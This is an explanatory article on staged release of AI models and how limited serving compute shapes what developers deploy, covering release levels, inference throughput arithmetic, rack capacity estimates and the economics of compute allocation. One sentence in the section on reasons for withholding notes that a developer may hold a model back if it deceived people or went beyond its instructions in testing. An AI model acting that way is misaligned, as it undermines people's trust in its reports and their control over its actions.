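# Staged release of AI models and the part limited serving compute plays in what is deployed

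## What releasing a model means and the stages in which it happens

Staged release means making an AI model available in steps, either by releasing smaller versions before larger ones or by giving a small group of users access before the general public. Companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often announce what a model can do months before outsiders can try it. Some of their models never go on sale. A developer may delay or withhold a model because it fears what people would do with it, distrusts the model itself, or lacks the many specialised chips needed to serve everyone who wants it. It is hard to establish how much each reason matters because much of the evidence stays inside the companies.

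### Training, inference and the chips behind both

A language model is a very long list of numbers called weights, or parameters, which are set by training. In the first phase, pre-training, a developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model gets something wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries. Post-training then makes the model useful, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that prove correct.

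Once a model is trained, running it to produce answers is called inference. Developers count the work in tokens, units of text roughly the length of a short word or part of one, and usually charge business customers by the token. Inference costs continue after the training run ends and grow with every request.

The computation needed to answer a request also grows with the request's difficulty. Many current models write out long chains of intermediate reasoning before they answer, and they tend to do better on hard problems when they reason for longer. The computation a model uses on one task when someone runs it is called test-time compute ("compute" means computing power). An impressive result may therefore have taken far more computation per question than a developer would offer an ordinary subscriber.

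A developer's chips have three main uses. Some do the training runs that produce finished models. Others are used for research, which includes the experiments, failed attempts and synthetic data generation that come before such a run. The rest run models for users and are called serving compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of that went to the final training runs of released models. Epoch AI, the research group that published their analysis, used press reports to estimate that OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference that year.

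The categories are less distinct when developers run their own models to write code and carry out experiments, which is inference but serves no customer. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a proposal for what companies should track, therefore lists internal inference and external deployment as separate uses.

All of these uses draw on the same stock of hardware. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of how a laboratory might split its computing power, quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool". That flexibility has limits, and Anthropic also warned investors that it could be left with poorly suited infrastructure if its needs changed. Still, a chip that is answering customers' questions is not training the next model at the same time. The opportunity cost of compute is what a developer gives up by using chips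 for one purpose rather than the next best one. Compute was Anthropic's biggest operating expense in the second quarter of 2026, at $5.6 billion, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

### From internal use to downloadable weights

Bengio and colleagues use "deployment" for putting a system to real use, including within the developer's own company, and "release" for giving other people access to the model. A model that a company's engineers use in their work can therefore be deployed but unreleased.

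*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) gives the standard classification, which has six levels from closed to open. At the closed end, nobody outside the developer can use the system, and outsiders may not know it exists. Gradual or staged release comes next. The third level is hosted access, where people use the model through a website or app while it runs on the developer's servers. At the fourth, an application programming interface (API) lets customers' software send requests to those servers. At the fifth, people can download the model's weights and run it on their own machines. A fully open release also includes the training data, code and documentation.

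Staged release fits this scale a little awkwardly because it describes a change over time, while the other levels describe a state. At most levels, the developer also makes a separate choice about whom to let in. In Solaiman's terms, access is "gated" when the developer selects its users and "public" when it does not. Gating works tolerably well for a hosted model, because the developer can monitor use and close accounts, but badly for downloadable weights, which anyone with a copy can pass on. The researcher Toby Shevlane coined the term "structured access" for controlled access in which a developer offers a model's capabilities through an interface where it can enforce rules, monitor use and withdraw permission. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that schemes of this kind all concern a developer's decisions about its own interface.

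The strongest models usually follow a simpler path. It starts with internal deployment, the developer's use of a model for its own work. Limited access follows, in which only selected or vetted organisations may use the model, and then general availability, when any customer can sign up. Some developers later publish the weights. Google has described its sequence as internal testing, then trusted testers outside the company, then a small portion of its users. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which grades companies on what they disclose, credits only seven developers with setting out the stages of a release.

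Even the term "internal" is used in different ways. Meta reserves it for models that only its own personnel can use, while others include models that a few outside experts can access. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), which collects these definitions, adds that a company's exclusive use of a model may be temporary or permanent. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Those who spoke of internal models generally meant models withheld from the public, though not necessarily from government agencies.

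A company can also withhold a model and sell another distilled from it. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, and it can produce a smaller model that has much of the original's skill but costs far less to run. One doctoral student whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected laboratories to train a large model, hold it back, and distil it into the cheaper ones that customers use. The public–internal gap is the difference in capability between a developer's best internal model and its best generally available one. It is hard to measure because, as Bengio and colleagues observe, outsiders know especially little about systems that companies use only in-house.

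### Released and still out of reach

Making a model available does not guarantee that people can use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes availability from access, which it treats as a matter of resources, technical usability and what the system is good for. Its clearest example concerns resources. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, for people to download. Running it at reduced numerical precision takes at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $25,000 each. Running it at the original precision takes eleven, or twelve if the user wants the model to handle the longest texts it can accept. The chips therefore cost between $200,000 and $300,000 in total, not including the servers that hold them.

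The requirement has since grown for the largest open models. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and recommended running it on at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips), which a small hospital may never be able to do. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, uses the case to argue that release records should track four dates for each model: when it is announced, when hosted access starts, when the weights are published, and when a particular kind of user can actually run it.

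The developer of a hosted model supplies the chips, so the barriers for customers are instead a high price, a waiting list, or a rate limit, which caps how much a customer may use the model in a given time. A model can be generally available and still be of little use to someone who reaches the cap after a few long tasks. Publishing the weights shifts the work of running the model from the developer to whoever downloads them. A shortage of serving compute may therefore explain why a company restricts a hosted model, but it does little to explain why the company withholds the weights.

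### Two meanings of "staged release"

"Staged release" originally meant releasing versions of a model in order of size. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four versions over nine months, smallest first. While a weaker version circulated, OpenAI and outside partners planned to look for misuse and study possible harms, and to use what they learned to help decide on the next release. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, which was one reason to start with the least capable version.

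"Staged release" now more often means giving a powerful model to a few organisations first while everyone else waits, as happened with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The meaning changed because the leading American companies came to offer their best models mostly through their own servers. They no longer had to choose between publishing a set of weights and withholding it. They could adjust access by customer and by feature, and tighten it again if something went wrong.

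The term "staged release" has become vaguer over time. It may mean that a company offers a weaker version before the full one, admits a small number of users, or opens the full model to everyone with certain functions switched off, such as fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data) or connections to other software. Some people instead use it to mean increasing openness, as when an interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) described releasing research papers first, then an API, and finally the weights. All these uses involve a narrow start and an interval for finding problems.

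The value of that interval depends on a developer's other protections. A slow start would add little if tests before release reliably caught dangerous abilities and safeguards (the filters, monitors and refusals that block certain uses of a released model) reliably worked. It matters more when the tests or safeguards are weak, or when a new model is far more capable than anything already on the market.

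The two meanings also differ in how much hardware the developer needs. People who downloaded GPT-2 ran it themselves, so OpenAI did not need spare chips to give more people access. With a hosted model, each new customer adds to the load on the developer's servers. A company that widens access to a hosted model slowly could equally be acting out of caution or waiting for a data centre to open.

### Why a developer might hold a model back

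Developers delay a model's public release for several common reasons. The model might help people do harm, for example by breaking into computer networks, and the developer may want better safeguards before giving the public access. The developer may also be worried about the model's own behaviour, if it deceived people or went beyond its instructions in testing.

The company may also not have enough chips to run the model for everyone who would use it. Even with enough chips, it may find that customers will not pay what the model costs to run, or that it can earn more by using the chips for something else. Rivals could copy a released model by distillation, which means sending it many questions and training their own model on the answers. A government may ask the company to wait, or to restrict the model to certain users.

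The reasons for limiting a release are hard to tell apart from outside because they can all lead to the same visible action. Admitting a few dozen organisations instead of millions of people reduces the opportunities for misuse, the load on the chips and the exposure to copying. A developer can also have several reasons at once. The doctoral student who foresaw laboratories distilling their own models expected them to withhold the original "not only because it's not economical but also because it risks distillation". If either reason would have been enough alone, removing one would not change the decision, so it has no single cause.

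The developer chooses which reasons to announce, often in a system card, a document that reports a model's tests and the reasons for the form of its release. A stated reason can be true but incomplete. In the registration statement that Gan quotes, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had delayed some releases and limited the initial availability of models so that safety measures could keep pace with capabilities. It also said that demand for its compute had historically exceeded supply. Both statements may be accurate, but readers can't tell from them which consideration decided any particular release.

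Developers have commercial reasons both to restrict access to a model and to release it publicly. Restricted access protects subscription revenue, usage data and control over a platform, and Commey points out that the developer keeps these benefits whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer. But a model that earns nothing is expensive to hold. In ten of Field and colleagues' interviews, financial pressure came up as a reason to expect public release, since companies that spend heavily on research have to show their investors revenue.

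Several kinds of evidence can narrow the possibilities. The theory of serving and allocation comes first because it explains how many users a stock of chips can support and when a company would rather use those chips for research. It can show that a shortage is plausible, but not that one occurred. Estimates of capacity, companies' own accounts and signs of rationing provide evidence of whether one did. Case histories, from GPT-2 to the releases that the US government asked companies to limit in 2026, then make it possible to compare the reasons developers gave with their circumstances. Published results from unreleased models and staff accounts give a partial view of what companies keep internal. Tests by outside evaluators and legal duties to disclose come last. They depend less on what a company chooses to announce, though evaluators can examine only the models they can access.

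## How many users a given stock of chips can serve

Running a language model uses a chip's arithmetic circuits, its memory, and its memory bandwidth, which is the rate at which data moves between the memory and those circuits. Different parts of a request are limited by different resources, so the number of users a stock of chips can support depends on the size of the model, how much text people send and receive, and how long they are willing to wait. Estimating this number shows when a developer could have a finished model but too few chips to offer it to everyone.

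### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A request begins with prefill, in which the model processes everything the user has sent, including any attached documents and the earlier conversation. The chips can work on all these tokens in parallel. They fetch the weights from memory once and apply them to thousands of tokens, so arithmetic takes most of the time. For every token, the model also computes numbers called keys and values, which it will need later to take that token into account. The chips store them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them at every step.

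In the next stage, decode, the model produces its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the chips must read the weights again, along with the user's KV cache, but do comparatively little arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) assumes that each stage takes as long as the slower of its arithmetic and its data movement, since chips can largely do both at once. On that assumption, arithmetic limits the speed of prefill, while memory bandwidth limits decode.

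*Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) models the cost of serving a language model at a given speed. For Meta's Llama 3 70B, the model implies that chips achieve about 17% of their peak arithmetic rate during decode, when they generate output tokens, and probably 50% or more during prefill, when they process input tokens. Input tokens should therefore cost about a third as much as output tokens, which was roughly the ratio in OpenAI's prices for GPT-4o.

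### Why users share each reading of the weights

Reading an entire model from memory to produce one token for one user would leave most of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. Operators therefore batch requests, so that the chips read the weights once and use them to produce the next token for each of many users.

Erdil's simplest case shows how many users a chip can usefully serve in one batch. A model has N parameters stored in p bytes each, on a chip that can read W bytes and do C operations per second. Reading the weights takes pN/W seconds, whatever the number of users. The arithmetic takes 2Nb/C seconds for a batch of b users, because each parameter needs one multiplication and one addition per user. The two times are equal when b = pC/(2W). Below that number, an extra user adds no time, because the chip can do the arithmetic while it reads the weights. Above it, an extra user slows everyone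 down, and the chip produces no more tokens per second in total.

For Nvidia's H100 chip, the formula gives a best batch size of about 300 users. The model's size, N, cancels out of the formula, so a larger model of this kind has the same best batch size, but each step takes longer.

Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts, in which much of the network is divided into sections, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. This reduces arithmetic, but with many users it does little to reduce how much of the model must be read from memory, because their tokens need different experts. If each token uses one expert in 30, a single user's token requires 3% of the experts, while a batch of 100 users requires about 97% on average. The second figure comes from Erdil's formula, which assumes that tokens spread evenly across experts. Such models are therefore most economical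 with very large batches.

### Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 chips

Epoch AI did the calculation for Kimi K2.6, an open model from Moonshot with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token. The calculation uses a rack of 72 linked Nvidia GB200 chips and a typical request of 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. Together, the chips have 13.4 terabytes (TB) of memory, a memory bandwidth of 576 TB per second, and a peak rate of 720 quadrillion operations per second on four-bit numbers.

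At four bits per parameter, the weights take up 500 gigabytes (GB). Reading them once takes 500 GB divided by 576 TB per second, or 0.87 milliseconds (ms). A decode step that uses the whole model takes at least this long.

Prefill needs about 64 billion operations per token for the weights, or 0.7 ms for 8,000 tokens. Attention, the part of the network that relates each token to the earlier ones, brings the total to about 1 ms per user. The resulting KV cache takes up about 280 megabytes. Over 1,000 decode steps, reading the weights takes 868 ms however many users share them, and reading the caches adds about 0.5 ms per user.

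Because decode leaves arithmetic idle, operators can fill the gaps by processing pieces of the next users' prompts, a technique called chunked prefill. The time to finish a batch is then the longer of two totals: the arithmetic, at 1.5 ms per user, or the data movement, at 869 ms plus 0.5 ms per user. They are equal at about 870 users. These formulas, which assume perfect hardware, give the following results:

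| Users at once | Time to finish the batch | Output tokens per second, whole rack | Output tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 s | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 400 | 1.07 s | 374,000 | 940 |
| 870 | 1.31 s | 667,000 | 770 |
| 1,740 | 2.61 s | 667,000 | 380 |

Going from 100 users to 870 raises the rack's output sixfold and slows each user by about 30%. Doubling the number of users again halves everyone's speed and adds no output. The figure of 870 is approximate because Epoch AI's calculation uses 0.5 ms per user for decode arithmetic, but its text also gives 0.3 ms, which would raise the limit to nearly 1,100. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, the limit falls to about 130 users, because attention arithmetic grows with the square of the prompt's length while the cache grows only linearly.

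Epoch AI also assumes speculative decoding, which most large providers probably use. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, so reading the weights once can yield several tokens. Erdil explains that if the large model gives a drafted token probability p and the small model gave it q, the system accepts the token with probability p/q, or always if p is at least q. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement for the rejected token from a corrected distribution. The output has the same distribution as if the large model had written it alone, so quality doesn't suffer.

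If the system drafts five tokens at a time and has an 80% chance of accepting each one, the formula gives about 3.4 tokens per pass. Epoch AI estimates that the best current methods give about a threefold gain in decode and a gain of 1.6 to 2 times overall, because prefill does not benefit. Speculative decoding helps only while bandwidth is the limit, because checking the extra tokens takes more arithmetic.

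Real hardware falls well short of its specifications, so Epoch AI corrected its model by fitting it to 111 runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture. The runs came from InferenceX, a benchmark of chips and serving software that SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes as reproducible and vendor-neutral. In the best fit, the chips achieved 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 ms per step. These corrections reduced the estimate for the rack from more than 600,000 output tokens per second to about 400,000.

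That figure is still an extrapolation, because even the highest-throughput runs used much smaller systems than a full rack. The uncorrected model had also overestimated the runs' throughput fivefold on average, though by less when throughput was high.

At 400,000 tokens per second, the rack could answer 400 requests of this kind every second, or nearly 35 million a day if they arrived evenly. Epoch AI required a speed of at least 35 tokens per second for each user, close to what several commercial services offered in May 2026. Dividing 400,000 by 35 gives an upper bound of about 11,400 answers in progress at once. The earlier figure of 870 is far lower because it is the number of users beyond which perfect hardware would gain nothing from adding more, not the most the rack could hold. The fixed delay on real hardware raises that number, since a larger batch spreads the delay over more users.

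Operators can therefore serve more users at once by responding to each more slowly. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), an article in a company newsletter, compares two results for Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system. With five requests at once, each received 161 tokens per second, and the first token nearly always arrived within 0.2 seconds. With 1,536 requests, total output was 60 times higher, but each request received 32 tokens per second, and one in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token.

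The same trade-off makes limited access expensive per token. Unless the few organisations with access send many requests, the chips process too few at once to spread the cost of each reading of the model's weights.

### A model ten times larger

Developers of closed models do not publish how large their models are, so this example uses a hypothetical one. It has 10 trillion parameters, of which 320 billion are active for each token, and runs on the same rack at the same four-bit precision.

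The model's weights take up 5 TB of the rack's 13.4 TB of memory, leaving 8.4 TB for users' caches, down from 12.9 TB. Storing the weights at eight bits would take 10 TB and leave 3.4 TB.

Reading the weights once now takes 8.7 ms at full memory bandwidth. At the 30% of that bandwidth that Epoch AI found in practice, it takes 29 ms, and the fixed delay brings each step to 34 ms. Without speculative decoding, each user would receive at most 29 tokens per second once the batch was large enough to need all the experts. That is below the minimum of 35, and spare arithmetic capacity in the rack would not raise it. The developer would have to use speculative decoding, spread the model over more chips, or offer a slower service.

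The rack's total output falls as well. If attention and the KV cache grow tenfold along with the weights, the rack produces a tenth as many tokens, or about 40,000 per second. If only the work on the weights grows, it produces about a sixth as many, or nearly 70,000 per second. A developer with a fixed number of racks could then serve between a tenth and a sixth as many requests as with the smaller model.

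Erdil's estimates for real models also show costs rising nearly in proportion to size. If each H100 costs $2 per hour and the model is run at a sensible balance of speed and cost, a million tokens cost $0.27 with Llama 3 70B and $1.31 with Llama 3.1 405B. The larger model has 5.8 times as many parameters and costs 4.9 times as much per token.

Spending more on hardware cannot fully restore the lost speed. Dividing a model among more chips shortens the time each needs to read its share of the weights, but the chips must also exchange results at every layer of the network, which takes longer as their number grows. Past some point, adding chips makes the model slower. Erdil derives a rule of thumb that the top speed of a model without experts falls with the square root of its size, so a model ten times larger would run about a third as fast. Measurements of Google's PaLM models fit the rule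 well. Their best times per token were 4, 13 and 32 ms for the models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters.

### Long contexts and long reasoning

Users can use up capacity just as quickly without any change in the model. When Epoch AI lengthened the prompt from 8,000 tokens to 25,000, estimated output fell to about 30% of its earlier level. At 128,000 tokens, a length that coding sessions easily reach, it fell to 2.5%. Applied to the single rack, those ratios give roughly these capacities:

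| Case | Output tokens per second, whole rack | Requests finished per second |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, 8,000-token prompt | 400,000 | 400 |
| Kimi K2.6, 25,000-token prompt | 120,000 | 120 |
| Kimi K2.6, 128,000-token prompt | 10,000 | 10 |
| Illustrative model ten times larger, 8,000-token prompt | 40,000 to 70,000 | 40 to 70 |

The fall at 128,000 tokens is probably too steep for a well-run service. Epoch AI treats every request as a single exchange with a prompt the chips have never processed. But a coding agent, a system that works through a task by calling a model repeatedly, sends nearly the same context each time with a little added. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) uses a benchmark built from recorded coding sessions and reports that the system could take more than 95% of the context from its cache, so it would have to process only about a twentieth of the prompt.

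Reusing the cache reduces arithmetic but requires more memory, because the cache must be stored between calls. For Kimi K2.6, the cache takes about 35 kilobytes (KB) per token, or 4.5 GB for a session of 128,000 tokens. The rack could hold about 2,900 such sessions alongside the model's weights. With the illustrative larger model, it could hold about 1,900 if the cache per token stayed the same size, and fewer than 200 if it also grew tenfold.

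Nexithon Technologies describes a test in which the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius served 512 coding sessions at once on eight chips. When the caches had to fit in the chips' own memory, the memory ran out and 60% of the prefill work went on reprocessing context. Adding flash storage for the caches raised output per chip-hour 3.7 times and increased the share of requests that received a first token within five seconds from 44% to 97%. WEKA has an interest in that result, but the arithmetic predicts the same mechanism.

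Two models of similar skill can differ several times over in how many long sessions the same chips can support, because some designs need much more cache per token. Large 2, from the French company Mistral, needs about 360 KB per token, so at 100,000 tokens of context the chips must read 36 GB of cache to generate each user's next token. The weights are 244 GB. Erdil calculates that with more than seven users, the chips spend more time reading caches than weights, and batching loses much of its benefit because each user has a separate cache. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its keys and values, and needs about 60 KB per token.

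Capacity falls most when model size, context length and required speed all increase. NVIDIA (2026) published results for the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 on coding and business tasks in which the median context grew from about 30,000 tokens to 200,000. On 48 GB300 chips, the system handled 48 requests at once at just over 50 tokens per second each, and its throughput was 46 tokens per second per chip. Epoch AI's estimate for the smaller Kimi K2.6 with short prompts works out to more than 5,000 tokens per second per chip. NVIDIA chose the GB300 result to contrast with its newer hardware, and the older chips may be capable of more.

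Another test, AA-AgentPerf, gives a much higher number of users on the same type of chip. It counts how many coding agents a system can support while meeting set targets, which NVIDIA lists as output speed and the wait for the first token. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives 57.5 agents per GB300 chip with the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Pro. Besides the smaller model and different targets, the higher number may partly be because an agent counts as active even while it waits for a program to finish and isn't using the model.

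Heavy test-time compute has a similar effect, because the chips must generate every token of a model's reasoning, whether or not the user sees it. Suppose a hard problem takes 100,000 tokens instead of 1,000. At 35 tokens per second, the request would occupy its place in the batch for 48 minutes instead of 29 seconds. At its full 400,000 tokens per second, the rack would finish four such problems per second, but it would probably run slower because the cache grows with every token. Running ten attempts in parallel and keeping the best would cut the number of problems finished by another factor of ten.

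Ordinary agents are less extreme, but a single agentic request still uses 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chat, according to NVIDIA, which cites usage data from the model marketplace OpenRouter.

### From a rack to a company

Suppose a developer wants to support a million agents at once, each with 25,000 tokens of context and 35 tokens per second. On the estimates above, Kimi K2.6 would need about 290 racks, or 21,000 chips. A model ten times larger in every respect would need about 2,900 racks, or 210,000 chips. A company with 50,000 chips to spare could serve Kimi K2.6 to all million agents, but the larger model to only about a quarter of them. A shortage of serving compute is therefore a plausible reason for limiting a very large model, even at a company with many chips.

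Applying the calculation to a particular company requires facts that outsiders usually lack, such as the size of the model. Epoch AI inferred that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was significantly larger than Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 from its price per output token, which was 7.5 times higher. If half of OpenAI's price was profit and Moonshot sold close to cost, both of which are guesses, GPT-5.5 would cost nearly four times as much to run. But a high price can also reflect a lack of competition or a wish to hold down demand.

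Outsiders would also need to know how large the KV cache is, how much context users send, how often the system can reuse it, and how many chips the company has set aside for customers. Epoch AI's model covers only two types of rack, which made up about 40% of the world's supply of AI computing power at the end of 2025. Other chips have different ratios of arithmetic to bandwidth and would reach their limits at different points. Demand also varies by hour, so a service with only enough chips for average demand will run short at peak times.

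Even complete information would not establish why a company held a model back, because a company short of chips could instead raise the price, serve the model more slowly, impose a rate limit, shorten the context that users may send, or cap how long the model reasons. The arithmetic gives the number of chips that general availability would require, and the developer then decides whether to commit that many.

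### How a costly model becomes affordable to serve

Several developments can make a model practical to serve some months after its developer finishes it. The simplest is better chips. A rack of GB300s has the same bandwidth as a rack of GB200s, but it has 50% more arithmetic throughput and more memory, at 20.7 TB. For the illustrative 5 TB model, the extra memory nearly doubles the space left for users' caches, from 8.4 TB to 15.7 TB.

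Comparing chips by arithmetic speed alone can badly understate such gains. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) introduced an index for Epoch AI that also accounts for memory and the links between chips. By the index's estimates, which Nexithon Technologies reports, a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 on agentic work but only 2.5 times its arithmetic speed. Nearly identical chips have 1.9 times the capacity when 72 of them are linked together instead of eight. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that world capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, nearly twice as much as raw computing power.

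The largest models appear to gain the most from newer chips. NVIDIA reports that the GB300 produced up to 15 times as many tokens per megawatt as the older H200 on DeepSeek V4 Pro, and up to 80 times as many on Kimi K3. Memory is a likely reason. K3's weights need about 1.4 TB at four bits, more than a server with eight H200s can hold, so the model must be split across servers linked by slower connections. In provisional results from NVIDIA, 32 of the newest chips, Vera Rubin, handled 1,024 K3 requests at once at about 50 tokens per second each, which is 28 times the output per chip of the GB300 system in the same test.

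Software can raise capacity without new hardware. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reports that the company's automated optimisation gave a DeepSeek model three times the peak output it had with vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, on the same chips. doubleAI is describing its own product, however, and a leading developer's software may already be well tuned when a model is new, leaving less to gain. Storing weights in fewer bits also raises capacity. In Erdil's calculations, going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the cost of serving Llama 3 70B from $0.70 to $0.23 per million tokens, though it may make the answers slightly worse.

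Operators can also run prefill on chips with high arithmetic throughput and decode on chips with fast memory. According to Voltgrid News' *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration* (2026), Nvidia and the chipmaker Cerebras announced on December 1, 2026 that they would combine their hardware this way, but had published no performance figures.

The combined effect for users was a more than tenfold drop in the price per token at a given level of performance between April 2023 and March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. That figure holds performance constant but not the model, so it includes smaller models that caught up with larger ones. A developer that shows an expensive model in the spring and sells the same abilities cheaply in the autumn may therefore be selling a different model.

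## How developers divide compute between training, research and customers

A developer with a fixed number of chips must divide chip time between serving customers, training and experiments. In economic terms, each hour should go wherever it is worth most. A model can therefore bring in more than it costs to run and still be a poor use of the chips, if another use would be worth more.

### What a chip-hour must earn

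A chip's hourly revenue is the price per token times the number of tokens it produces in an hour. Serving a model is worthwhile only if this revenue at least matches the opportunity cost of the compute, which is the value of the best other use of that hour, such as serving another model, training the next one or running experiments.

A large model produces fewer tokens per hour, so it needs a higher price. On the estimates given earlier, a rack of 72 chips can produce about 400,000 tokens per second with a trillion-parameter model, and perhaps a tenth as many with a model ten times larger. Suppose that the developer charges only for output tokens, can sell everything the rack produces, and gets $1 per million tokens for the smaller model. These prices are invented, but they show how the rule works:

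| Model | Price per million tokens | Tokens per rack-hour | Revenue per rack-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | $1 | 1,440 million | $1,440 |
| Larger | $5 | 144 million | $720 |
| Larger | $10 | 144 million | $1,440 |
| Larger | $15 | 144 million | $2,160 |

The larger model must sell at ten times the smaller model's price to earn as much from the same rack. At five times the price, it earns half as much, $720 an hour instead of $1,440. If each chip cost $4 per hour, the rack would cost $288 an hour, and the developer's accounts would show an hourly profit of $432 on the larger model. The developer would still be $720 an hour worse off than if it had kept the rack on the smaller model.

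This result depends on unmet demand for the smaller model. Once customers have bought all the tokens they want at $1 per million, another rack serving that model earns nothing, so the developer gives up less by using the rack for a large model. The same is true at night, when traffic falls. Each rack for the large model has to be worth more than the least valuable work it would replace, so a few racks may be justified long before thousands are. If a few organisations will pay $15 per million tokens and most customers won't pay $10, the rule favours limited access at a high price.

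Flat-rate subscriptions make a large model harder to offer. Suppose a developer needs to earn $1 per million tokens on a smaller model and $10 on a larger one. A subscriber who pays $20 a month and generates 10 million tokens pays $2 per million, which is twice what the developer needs for the smaller model but a fifth of what it needs for the larger one. The developer might then sell the larger model by the token and either keep it out of subscriptions or cap subscribers' use.

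Research has no market price, so a developer has to guess how much another experiment will add to its future revenue. A company that expects a lot from its next model can justify giving research almost any share of its chips. Outsiders can't observe that expectation, so opportunity cost can explain nearly any division of compute after the fact. The explanation is easier to test against changes over time. If opportunity cost is limiting access to a model, access should widen when chips become more plentiful or the model becomes cheaper to run, even if its safeguards stay the same.

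### Marginal cost and opportunity cost

In April 2026, Ben Thompson applied the idea of marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, to AI companies in Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*. A company that spent $1,000 on a factory and spends $10 on each widget will keep making widgets as long as they sell for more than $10, even if it never recovers the $1,000. AI chips are an upfront cost like the factory, and their electricity costs a fraction of what the chips do. A company that has them will therefore keep them running, and its main decision is what to run on them.

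Microsoft, Stratechery's main example, rents out computing power through its Azure cloud service and also runs its own AI products. When Azure's growth fell short of investors' expectations, the chief financial officer, Amy Hood, explained that new chips went first to Microsoft's Copilot products, then to research and development, and only then to Azure. Hood said that the growth figure "would have been over 40" if all the chips that came online in the previous two quarters had gone to Azure. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, added that Microsoft's own products had higher margins and more valuable customers over time. Hood and Nadella had a disappointing number to explain, but their account shows that Microsoft turned away paying customers because it valued other uses of its chips more.

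In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) describes the same expense as a marginal cost, because a model that uses more computation per request costs more to run for each additional customer. Which description fits depends on the time period. A company can add few chips within a few weeks, so a new customer's requests displace other work. Over a year or two, it can buy more chips to serve that customer, and the cost is then the price of those chips.

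In a December 2026 memo, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff that the company would sometimes build for "people and companies who can pay for a new capability" before it could offer the capability to everyone (quoted in Neely, 2026, *When the growth story becomes a revenue story (OpenAI)*). About 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, and most of them don't pay, so they would get these capabilities last.

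### When serving overtakes training

Serving a popular model eventually takes more computation than training it. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Serving takes about 2N operations for each token the model reads or writes. Training takes three times as much computation per token because the algorithm must also work backwards through the network to calculate how to adjust each weight.

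Serving therefore uses more compute than training once 2N times the number of tokens served exceeds 6ND, which happens after 3D tokens. The number of parameters, N, cancels out, so the threshold doesn't depend on model size.

For example, a model with 100 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Each token served takes 2 × 10¹¹ operations, so serving 60 trillion tokens uses as much compute as training. At a trillion tokens a day, serving would reach that total in two months.

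Measured in chip time, serving matches training after fewer tokens, because chips do less arithmetic per second when they generate text. With 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per request, serving would take as much chip time as training after about 50 trillion tokens. This assumes that chips run at 50% of their peak rate when training and processing prompts, and at 17% when generating answers, which is the figure Erdil's model implied for Llama 3 70B. If the model only generated text, serving would match training after about 20 trillion tokens.

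These formulas cover only the final training run, which took about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. Denain and Wu estimate that the share was 22.6% at the Chinese company MiniMax and 12.3% at its competitor Z.ai in slightly later periods. OpenAI spent an estimated three times as much or more on inference in 2024 as on final training runs, but its inference spending was only slightly more than a third of its research and development compute spending. Experiments that never lead to a released model may therefore be the largest use of compute that could otherwise serve customers.

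### Smaller models trained for longer

A developer that expects heavy use can reduce the total compute for training and serving by training a smaller model on more data. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) calculates how much smaller the model should be and how much more data it needs. The calculation starts from the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted to about 400 training runs in 2022. The formula estimates a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, as E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters in the model, D is the number of tokens in its training data, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the runs. Increasing N or D lowers the loss, but never below E.

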